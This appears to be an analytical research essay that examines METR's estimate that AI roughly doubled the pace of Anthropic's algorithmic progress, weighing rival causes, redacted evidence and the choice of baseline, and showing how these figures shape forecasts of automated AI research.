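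The confidence interval understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include in the fit. METR also varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, which changes how far apart the models are on the scale. With these other analysis choices, the estimates ranged from 1.1x, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9x, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

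When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9x to 1.4x. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. AECI may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, in which case 1.9x is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the comparison is misleading because the other developers' scores overstate what their models can do.

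The choice of earlier period could matter too. METR's main comparison starts in March 2024. Cotra describes a comparison with the twelve months before October 2025, and *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's statement that the past year's progress matched that of the two years from October 2023. These comparisons agree only if Anthropic's earlier pace was steady.

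The unreleased models help show whether Anthropic's pace changed or its scores jumped once. Mowshowitz thinks someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a one-time jump at Mythos Preview, with the same slope before and after. The internal models' scores keep rising too quickly to fit that account. For models Anthropic never released, METR could use the date when most employees got access.

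dprkay refitted METR's graph in several ways. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matched the data quite well. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks later, to allow for the delay before a new model affects research, raised the ratio to 1.69. The graph therefore seems to contain both a one-time gain and a faster continuing pace, and a fit without the jump attributes some of the one-time gain to the pace. dprkay's own view is that progress ran at about 1.5x for much of 2026 and reached 2x only recently. The error bars are large enough that dprkay doesn't rule out a single straight line.

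A later result gives some support to the faster pace. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in early December Anthropic published an AECI score of 186.3 for an internal model, compared with 179.4 for its best public model, Claude Fable 5.2. One reply judged the new score to be on the recent trend. A gain of 6.9 points would take about six months at the old pace of 13.6 points a year, but about three months at the 29 points a year that dprkay reads from METR's graph. A single result is again weak evidence, though METR didn't use it to fit the trend.

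### What readers can't check

Anthropic had the right to redact any information that wasn't already public, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. The findings did depend on redacted material, which included most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers.

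According to Bot Mutiny, METR's table of redacted material lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress matter most here because they would let a reader compare improvement in methods directly, instead of inferring it from benchmark scores that also depend on compute. The AECI graph is public, so others can refit it as dprkay did. But Cotra notes that Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for its estimate of AI's share of the acceleration, so others can't recalculate that share.

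Readers might still disagree if they saw the missing evidence. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. One Anthropic researcher quoted in the assessment favoured an explanation that doesn't involve AI, but that explanation is redacted. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

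Anthropic could also decline individual requests from METR, which neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. These arrangements warrant some caution, but the redactions are a bigger problem because they prevent anyone else from finding an honest mistake.

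### Anthropic's reading of the evidence

Anthropic had already stated in its public risk report, published in August, that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered an overall factor above 2 plausible. Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97x from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

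METR thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because nobody can distinguish 1.97 from 2 with data this noisy, and the public wording suggests a distance from the threshold that the private figures don't support. Chan and Huamani quote METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

METR and Anthropic disagreed more about the speed of progress than about immediate danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which requires a doubling of progress.

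The August report also shows how much the conclusion can depend on the measure. An internal model in the report, Model 2, scored only 1.5 AECI points above Claude Mythos 5. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the document, Mowshowitz equates this gap to about a month of progress. However, Model 2 did much better than Mythos Preview, which had scored 54.8%, on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz guesses that AECI underrates Model 2 because Anthropic built it for internal use and didn't give it a full range of general skills. If he is right, a company that concentrates on research skills could speed up its research a great deal before a general index rises much.

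Anthropic's published estimates of the speed-up rose during the autumn. Mowshowitz cites at least 1.5x from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7x from a later system card for a Haiku model. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate to METR's 1.9x. If the estimate rises with each new set of models, progress may still be accelerating, and a single straight line fitted from October 2025 would then understate the latest pace.

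### Calculating AI's share

The measured pace is 1.9 times the earlier pace, an increase of 0.9. METR tentatively attributed 80% of this increase to AI, or 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Adding that to the earlier pace of 1 gives an acceleration due to AI of 1.72x. Lifland and colleagues also get about 1.7x.

Suppose algorithmic progress is now 1.9 times as fast as it was earlier, and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. If AI's contribution were the only change, the pace would be 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times the earlier pace. The progress multiplier instead compares the actual pace with what it would be now without AI's contribution. If the other 20% of the acceleration remained, the pace without AI would be 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18 times the earlier pace, so the multiplier would be 1.9/1.18, or about 1.61x.

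The range of plausible inputs gives a wide range of answers:

| Measured pace | AI's share of the acceleration | Earlier pace plus AI's part | Actual pace divided by pace without AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9x | 80% | 1.72x | 1.61x |
| 1.9x | 50% | 1.45x | 1.31x |
| 1.4x | 80% | 1.32x | 1.30x |
| 1.3x | 80% | 1.24x | 1.23x |
| 3x | 80% | 2.60x | 2.14x |

The 80% applies to the pace in October 2026, not to all of Anthropic's gains over the preceding year. METR thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. If AI's share of the acceleration rose steadily from 20% to 80% over the year while the total pace stayed at 1.9x, Anthropic would have made 10.8 months of extra progress, and AI would account for half of that, or 5.4 months. Applying 80% to the whole year would attribute 8.6 months to AI.

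This example works only if the other causes happen to fade at the same rate as AI's help grows. It may be more natural to suppose that the total pace rose too, as dprkay does. In one version of their forecast, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI speeds up progress by only 1.2x in May 2026, which implies a steep rise to 1.7x by November. The AECI data are too sparse to show whether the total pace rose by a similar amount.

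According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR had no decisive evidence for AI's share, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on it. AI could have made a difference by allowing more experiments. A researcher told METR that people used to skip some because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now tried far more ideas. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although staff described early signs that it might soon. Most of AI's contribution therefore had to come from making people more productive.

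### Other causes of a faster pace

Training compute is the easiest alternative explanation to test with internal records. Anthropic could compare the compute used for each model with the earlier growth in compute, and METR, which saw the data, ruled out faster growth as the cause. dprkay points out that this statement may refer only to the rate of growth, in which case Mythos Preview could still have benefited from a one-time increase in size.

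Tadepalli argues that the compute researchers use for experiments explains much of the acceleration, and this argument doesn't depend on larger training runs. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling experiment compute relative to the earlier trend makes algorithmic progress 1.37 times as fast and overall progress 1.24 times as fast. That would account for about a quarter of an acceleration to 1.9x, which is more than the 20% that METR's estimate leaves for all causes other than AI. Moving existing chips from safety work to capabilities could have a similar effect without any purchases, so the check that Anthropic dropped would have been useful here.

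By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned hiring in their interviews, and one called it the biggest factor. Greenblatt's formula suggests that hiring can't explain most of the change. To reach 1.9x through extra staff alone, Anthropic would need roughly 9 to 50 times the staff expected from its earlier growth, depending on how much efficiency large teams lose. To explain just the fifth of the acceleration that METR attributes to other causes, it would need about two to three times the staff expected from that growth. These figures assume that new staff are as good as the old ones. A few exceptional researchers could contribute much more, and headcount records wouldn't show it.

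Reasoning training is a more serious rival explanation. Epoch AI fitted several curves to past data and tested how well each predicted results left out of the fit. On three of four capability measures, including ECI, two straight lines with different slopes did best, and the acceleration seemed to come from reasoning models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist argues that this change in the industry's trend was mainly a change at OpenAI, whose pace roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both companies got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, and that Anthropic got it later.

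Two points support the argument. Anthropic's change is visible in the ordinary ECI, so it doesn't appear only in the company's internal index. And nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to coding agents, which were still poor in 2024, so a doubling can happen without them. If OpenAI's earlier acceleration makes the comparison period faster, the argument would also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4x when all developers are included.

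AI assistance, rather than reasoning training, may explain the acceleration. Anthropic's latest models came after a year in which AI tools improved enormously, and METR, which had access to Anthropic's reinforcement-learning data, judged that AI was now the main cause. Both explanations could be partly true if reasoning training started the acceleration in late 2025 and AI assistance kept it going when the first gains ran out. The continued rise through November 2026 doesn't distinguish them, since nostalgebraist describes OpenAI's trend as roughly straight after its break as well. A better test would hold the amount of reinforcement learning fixed and measure how much the methods have improved.

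Data and distillation can raise scores even if researchers aren't discovering methods any faster. In dprkay's refit, the Opus models improved at 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 points of the Mythos line. That can't continue for long, because Opus would overtake the larger models. One explanation is that Anthropic began distilling Opus from Mythos, which temporarily boosted the smaller models. dprkay thinks this is only part of the explanation, because Opus 5.5 is already close to the Mythos trend. To check how much data contributed, Anthropic could train the same small model on last year's data and on this year's, a method Patel and Han used on public collections.

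Tuning to benchmarks would raise AECI more than it raised the models' real usefulness. METR said this might have inflated the estimate and noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated. A company can test for it by keeping some benchmarks away from everyone who trains models. Another check is pretraining loss, the error a model makes when predicting text after the first stage of training, since later training on benchmark questions can't change it. In December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's pretraining losses since 2023, including those of three unreleased models from August, September and November. 机器之心 reports that the November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2. This suggests that its gains didn't come only from benchmark tuning, though pretraining loss doesn't measure later stages of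 training.

Like benchmark curves, loss curves can show an acceleration without identifying its cause. On 24 November, METR published an analysis of OpenAI's pretraining losses, which also showed an acceleration. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that doesn't require AI to have sped up research. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and the acceleration began around March 2026 with a model known as Spud. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If a company's methods improve steadily but the improvements go unused in large training runs for two years, its models will fall behind and then catch up suddenly. Compared with a line fitted to the slow years, the catch-up would look like a dramatic acceleration even though research never sped up. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but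 thinks METR should have considered it.

### Another company as a comparison

Because the past differs from the present in many ways, it helps to compare two companies over the same period. If AI assistance doubled progress at Anthropic, another company with similar models should show some of the same effect. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, makes this argument using data that OpenAI published in November. The number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off, even though researchers' use of coding tools had risen by about 900% since July and a naive reading of the lines of code per contributor would suggest that staff were eight times as productive. Grendel1209 concludes that the data count against METR's finding.

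OpenAI's figures are good evidence that a large rise in code needn't bring a similar rise in experiments, but they are much weaker evidence about the pace of progress at Anthropic. The number of experiments doesn't measure how much the models improved. If compute is scarce, better tools can't let researchers run many more experiments, but they might still help them choose better ones or get more from each.

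A proper comparison would need a second company that used AI much less, with the same index, the same earlier period and similar records for both companies. If every leading company adopts similar assistants at about the same time, their shared acceleration could come from AI, cheaper chips or a new training method they all copied.

### From the earlier pace to the limited-AI baseline

The comparison isn't invalid just because Anthropic had fewer staff and chips in 2024 than in 2026. Its staff and compute were also growing during the earlier period, while new improvements were becoming harder to find, and the slope of the earlier trend line reflects both. Extending that line assumes that staff and compute keep growing, and research keeps getting harder, at the same rates as before. The comparison becomes inaccurate if any of these rates changes.

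The limited-AI baseline makes no such assumption, because it keeps today's staff, chips and research problems. Suppose the earlier pace is 1 and the present pace is 1.9. If extra hiring and compute would have raised the pace to 1.18 without AI, the multiplier is 1.61x, as calculated above. But if improvements have become so hard to find that the pace would have fallen to 0.8 without AI, the multiplier is 1.9/0.8, or about 2.4x. AI then adds 1.1 to the pace, while the measured acceleration is only 0.9, so AI's share of the acceleration is 122%. The share exceeds 100% because AI has offset a slowdown as well as producing the whole measured gain.

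METR's earlier period already includes some AI help, so the historical comparison understates AI's contribution. If AI raised the average pace in that period by a factor of 1.05, removing that help increases the 1.61x estimate to about 1.69x. The correction would be larger if AI was more useful in 2025 than this assumes. An earlier comparison period would reduce the problem, but it would have fewer models to fit, and the company would have differed more from what it is today.

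Synthetic data has the opposite effect. Gains from better synthetic data count as acceleration relative to the earlier pace but largely cancel out under the limited-AI baseline. Someone who attributes all such gains to AI will get a higher share than someone who counts only research work. Because METR's reasons are redacted, readers can't check how much this affects the 80% figure.

### Records that would make the estimate checkable

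Companies could collect much better evidence than a trend line fitted to a few benchmark scores. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al., March 2026) recommends that companies and outside organisations track metrics on automation, including how researchers divide their time and what share of research spending goes to capital, such as computing, instead of labour.

Time records would help test claims about researcher uplift. If staff used to spend half their week writing code and now spend a tenth, the freed time limits how much they could have gained from faster coding alone. Any larger gain must have come from more valuable code or from AI's help with other work. The records would have to start before the next change in tools so that the comparison doesn't rely on memory.

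A rising capital share could mean that a company is replacing labour with computing, or that it has bought chips for a larger training run. Breaking compute down into final training runs, experiments, data generation and AI assistants would remove most of that ambiguity. It would also let an auditor test Tadepalli's explanation directly by checking whether experiment compute had grown faster than its earlier trend.

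A dated list of improvements would be even more useful. For each new method, the company could record how much training compute it saved at two or more model sizes, who had the idea, who implemented it and how much compute the experiments used. An auditor could then calculate the rate of algorithmic progress without relying on benchmarks, and check whether it rose when researchers got a better model. The list wouldn't show AI's share of the progress by itself, because people might have found some of the same methods a few months later. But it would narrow the disagreement to particular improvements, and researchers could estimate how long each would have taken without AI.

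Companies would be reluctant to publish such a list because competitors could learn from it which methods work. An auditor could instead publish quarterly totals, such as the combined compute savings and the growth in staff and experiment compute. Several auditors could also use the full records to estimate AI's share independently and publish their results, so readers would at least know how much informed people disagreed.

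## How the baseline affects forecasts

Forecasters use estimates of AI's contribution to research to predict when much better AI will arrive. They multiply a rate of progress by the speedup from AI, work out how much better the next models will be, and then estimate how much those models will speed up research. The rate and the speedup have to refer to the same baseline, because a mistake in the first step carries over into all the later ones.

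### One cycle of a forecasting model

If a company's training compute and algorithmic efficiency would each triple in a year without AI's research help, and each tripling adds 7.5 points to its capabilities index, its baseline pace is 15 points a year. If AI now makes its algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, then over the next six months the company gains 3.75 points from compute and 3.75 × 1.5 ≈ 5.6 from algorithms, or about 9.4 in total.

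The forecaster then needs a rule for how much more the better models will help. In this example, AI's contribution, the part of the multiplier above 1, doubles with every 10-point gain in the index. A gain of 9.4 points raises it from 0.5 to 0.96, so the multiplier for the next six months is 1.96. The table continues the calculation and adds a second company whose multiplier starts at 1.2.

| Period | First company's multiplier | Points gained | Second company's multiplier | Points gained |
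|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–6 | 1.50 | 9.4 | 1.20 | 8.3 |
| Months 7–12 | 1.96 | 11.1 | 1.35 | 8.8 |
| Months 13–18 | 3.07 | 15.2 | 1.65 | 10.0 |

The companies' gains differ by about one point in the first six months but by more than five in the last six. After 18 months, the first has gained about 36 points and the second 27. Without AI's help, each would have gained 22.5.

The AI Futures Project's model represents the same cycle in more detail. It separates coding, which lets a company run experiments faster, from "research taste", which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Limited experiment compute reduces the benefit of faster coding, and each further improvement takes more research effort than the last.

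Changes in modelling affected the *AI 2027* group's views more than the evidence that had come in since *AI 2027*. When the group replaced its forecasting model in December 2025, its median date for full automation of coding moved about three to five years later. Most of that shift came from changes to how the model handled AI's help with research, including smaller speedups before full automation.

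### Counting the same help twice

Suppose progress without AI would run at a rate of 1.0, AI already raises it to 1.2, and later AI systems reach a multiplier of 1.7 relative to no AI. The correct forecast is 1.7. Multiplying the observed rate of 1.2 by 1.7 gives 2.04, which is 20% too high. The correct multiplier for the observed rate is 1.7/1.2, or about 1.42.

Forecasters don't need to remove any AI help from the observed rate of progress if the later multiplier is relative to that rate. For example, the 1.7x that Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's report is relative to Anthropic's historical pace, so a forecaster can multiply that pace by 1.7 directly.

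Double counting is harder to notice when it happens while fitting a model to past data. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project's model treated the present rate of progress as the rate people would have achieved without AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) dropped this approximation because AI's contribution was no longer negligible.

Misjudging the current rate of progress distorts forecasts. If a company gains 15 index points a year at a rate of 1.2, each unit of progress is worth 12.5 points. A forecaster who thinks the rate is 1.0 will value each unit at 15 points. Once the rate reaches 1.7, this forecaster will expect 25.5 points a year, but the company will gain only 21.25. The forecaster will therefore expect to see a milestone 40 points away in about 19 months instead of 23.

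### The August forecast

The August update predicted when an "Automated Coder" would arrive. At that point, the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's preferred method starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at such companies, and assumes that (uplift − 1) doubles at regular intervals. Subtracting 1 isolates AI's contribution, since an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. The remaining time is

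doubling time × log₂[(target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1)].

Daniel Kokotajlo's median guesses were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20x. AI's contribution has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings or 21 months, so coding is automated in May 2028. With the other two guesses unchanged, the starting value has a large effect:

| Present uplift | Doublings needed | Months from mid-August 2026 | Coding automated |
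|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| 1.3x | 6.0 | 30 | February 2029 |
| 1.6x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| 2x | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |

Moving from 1.3x to 1.6x brings the date forward by exactly one doubling time, because 0.6 is twice 0.3. The top row uses the figure from METR's second developer trial that Kokotajlo treated as roughly a lower bound, and the bottom row uses Anthropic's staff poll. The dates based on these two sources are more than two and a half years apart.

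The choice of reference year can produce the same five-month shift. If older AI tools gave an uplift of 1.23x over no AI, an uplift of 1.6x over no AI is only 1.3x over those tools. A forecaster who starts from the 1.3x but keeps a target of 20x over no AI will get a date five months too late.

Expressing every figure relative to the older tools still changes the forecast, because it changes the doubling time. Suppose uplift over no AI rose from 1.5x to 2x in the past five months. AI's contribution, the part of uplift above 1, then doubled, and at that rate uplift would reach a target of 20x in 21 months. Relative to old tools worth 1.2x, uplift rose from 1.25x to 1.67x, and the part above 1 grew 2.7-fold. The doubling time is then 3.5 months, and uplift would reach the equivalent target of 16.7x (20/1.2) in 16 months. AI's contribution can't grow exponentially relative to both baselines,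 and no AI is the more natural choice because the part above 1 then covers everything AI contributes.

The doubling time is uncertain too. In Anthropic's staff surveys, uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, a doubling time of about two months. The group raised this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview had scored above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower. If staff always exaggerate AI's contribution by the same proportion, the surveys give the right doubling time but a starting value that is too high. If their exaggeration has grown, the surveys also give too short a doubling time.

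The target has little effect on the forecast by comparison. In the group's full model, the target is 32x in the median case, which would add only three and a half months.

Lifland and colleagues also made forecasts from METR's time horizons and from AI companies' revenue, and found it encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates. But the same few people chose the inputs for each method, so this is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be. Their individual median dates were much further apart: November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

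### The November update

Less than three months later, METR's report led Lifland and colleagues to estimate that AI was speeding up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Even Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the most aggressive of the three, had put the probability of a speedup that large by November below 4%.

凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, explains how the group compared this with *AI 2027*. The forecasters used their model to reproduce the scenario's approximate trend, which reached 1.7x around April 2027. Reaching 1.7x in early November 2026 is about five months earlier. They couldn't take this figure directly from the scenario because its multipliers cover only algorithmic progress. At one point, its fictional company makes a week and a half's worth of algorithmic progress each week. If algorithms supply two thirds of all progress, that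 1.5x is only 1.33x overall, and 1.7x overall corresponds to about 2.05x for algorithms.

The five-month figure also applies only to this one quantity. In August, the group had estimated from a wider set of measures that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed.

The forecasts moved by more than five months. Kokotajlo had given even odds that a superhuman AI researcher, a system good enough that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI, would exist before 2029. Now all the forecasters expect one in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly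 because coding agents had improved faster than expected.

The November forecasts come from several methods, which depend on the baseline to different degrees.

| Method | Main evidence | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations that match the 1.7x | Acceleration due to AI | February 2027 |
| Extending the trend in research taste | Recent pace of progress, whatever its cause | July or September 2027 |
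| Extending the growth in uplift per index point | Uplift and index scores | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's automation levels | Share of research tasks at each level | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in labour uplift | Staff estimates | Mid-2028 |

For the earliest date, the forecasters ran their model many times with different parameters and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x in November 2026. If METR's 80% is too high, they kept the wrong runs, and with a lower figure they would have kept slower ones. The forecast became later when they also required a speedup of 1.2x in May, because AI's contribution had typically grown faster than that in the runs they had kept.

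Filtering can also fail if the model's structure was wrong, rather than just some of its parameters, because the few runs that happen to reach 1.7x may then be a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had missed the acceleration but reached no strong conclusion.

The research-taste forecast is more robust to mistakes about AI's share. It assumes that AI's help causes no further acceleration, and still gives a date in 2027 because the recent pace has been so fast. But it depends on that pace continuing, which is less likely if a one-time gain caused it.

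### If the acceleration compounds

Cotra published a more dramatic extrapolation the day after METR's report. She reasoned that if AI is already speeding up researchers by perhaps 10x, better models should speed them up further, so later models should arrive sooner. She concluded that naively extrapolating this compounding implies superintelligence within a year.

A company working at twice its old pace makes what used to be a year's progress in six months. If each further year's worth takes half as long as the one before, the times are 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and their sum never exceeds 12 months. The next table shows how long ten of these years' worth of progress would take under other assumptions.

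| Pace now | Each year's worth takes half as long as the last | 20% less time than the last | The same time as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 18 months | 41 months | 92 months |
| 2x | 12 months | 27 months | 60 months |
| 3x | 8 months | 18 months | 40 months |

The rows cover the range of present paces that would not have surprised METR. The slowest pace takes 2.3 times as long as the fastest within any column, and the weakest feedback takes five times as long as the strongest within any row. Feedback strength therefore matters more here than the present pace, and the evidence about feedback strength is weaker.

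Cotra said that she had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the redacted evidence, that her 10x estimate was very uncertain, and that her conclusion applies only if the acceleration compounds. Part of her argument also counts against her conclusion, because if AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace, it has to grow even faster to produce further acceleration.

### Why the feedback could be weaker

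*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* turns this contest into a condition. Cunningham and colleagues use elasticities, which give the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating with human staff and compute held fixed. It does if

a + b × c > 1,

where a is the direct effect of existing algorithmic efficiency on the rate of new improvements, b is its effect on AI capability, and c is the effect of AI capability on research. A low value of a means that ideas get harder to find quickly. With a = 0.4, b = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the sum is 0.8. When efficiency doubles, the yearly improvement less than doubles, so the percentage growth rate falls. If c rises to 1.4, the sum is 1.1 and growth speeds up.

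In the September calibration, the condition held only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Engineers' reports suggested a gain of about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, though the gain per point seemed to be rising. If the index rises 15 points a year, a 9% gain per point multiplies productivity by 3.6 annually, and a 15% gain multiplies it by 8.

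METR's later findings are consistent with a return above or below the threshold. If uplift grew from nothing to Cotra's 10x over the past year, while Anthropic's index rose by about 29 points, the average return was 8% per point. If all of that growth happened in the last six months, while the index rose by half as many points, the average return was 17% per point. This check is rough because Anthropic's index may not have the same scale as Epoch AI's, but it shows that a forecast can depend on how much AI was helping a year ago as well as how much it helps now.

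AI can still speed up research a great deal below the threshold. Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* considers fully automated research with compute growing at its usual rate. An initial improvement produces better AI, which adds a second improvement r times as large as the first, then a third r² times as large, and so on. For r below 1, the total is 1/(1 − r) times the initial improvement, so the feedback makes progress twice as fast when r is 0.5 and ten times as fast when r is 0.9. With Davidson's best guesses, which also allow for the number of automated researchers growing faster than human staff, software progress becomes 3.3 times as fast and overall progress 2.1 times as fast.

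The 2.1x figure is relative to Davidson's baseline of research by a growing human staff. Anthropic's present pace already includes AI's help, so multiplying it by 2.1 would count that help twice.

Limited experiment compute could weaken the feedback later, and Davidson finds it plausible that it will cap the speedup at several times today's pace. METR saw no evidence of serious bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted much of that analysis. In the AI Futures Project's model, a shortage of experiment compute makes further gains in coding matter less and less, and the fastest takeoffs usually require AI's research taste to improve faster than ideas get harder to find.

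Research may also be hard to divide among many AI systems. In standard models, adding researchers brings diminishing returns, but the speedup has no upper limit. If n researchers speed up research by a factor of n^0.4, for example, a million speed it up about 250x. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, written for Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) argues that the speedup does have a limit at any given time. If only a thousand AI systems could work usefully at once, the speedup would not exceed about 16x, however many a company ran.

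Trammell gives two reasons for the limit. Experiments contain steps that must wait for earlier steps, and researchers need to learn from each other's results and avoid duplicating each other's work. Better tools, such as Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of agents, raise the limit. If they raise it as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the standard forecasts hold. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than AI technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain steady growth, automation makes progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

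AI agents doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers because they can share code and context immediately. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time gain, but copies of one model tend to share the same biases, which makes a large team less useful. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents a fixed problem, such as the NanoGPT contest, and finding the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

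### Which disagreements concern the baseline

Tadepalli and nostalgebraist dispute the baseline because they credit experiment compute or reasoning training with much of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI. Better company records could largely settle the disagreement.

Other critics accept METR's figures but disagree about what follows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks Anthropic's acceleration should have been clear months earlier, yet puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He points out that small changes in the rate of acceleration can move such dates a lot. Davidson agrees that full automation of research is closer than he had thought, but is less confident than the AI Futures Project that progress will then keep accelerating. These disagreements concern research with far more AI labour than any company has yet used, so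 records of past progress can't resolve them.

Davidson argues that anyone who accepts that progress has sped up but doubts that AI caused it has to find another cause. If hiring and compute didn't grow faster either, the same research effort must now produce more progress than before. That would strengthen the feedback once AI does the research, so someone who rejects METR's 80% figure can't simply return to an earlier forecast.
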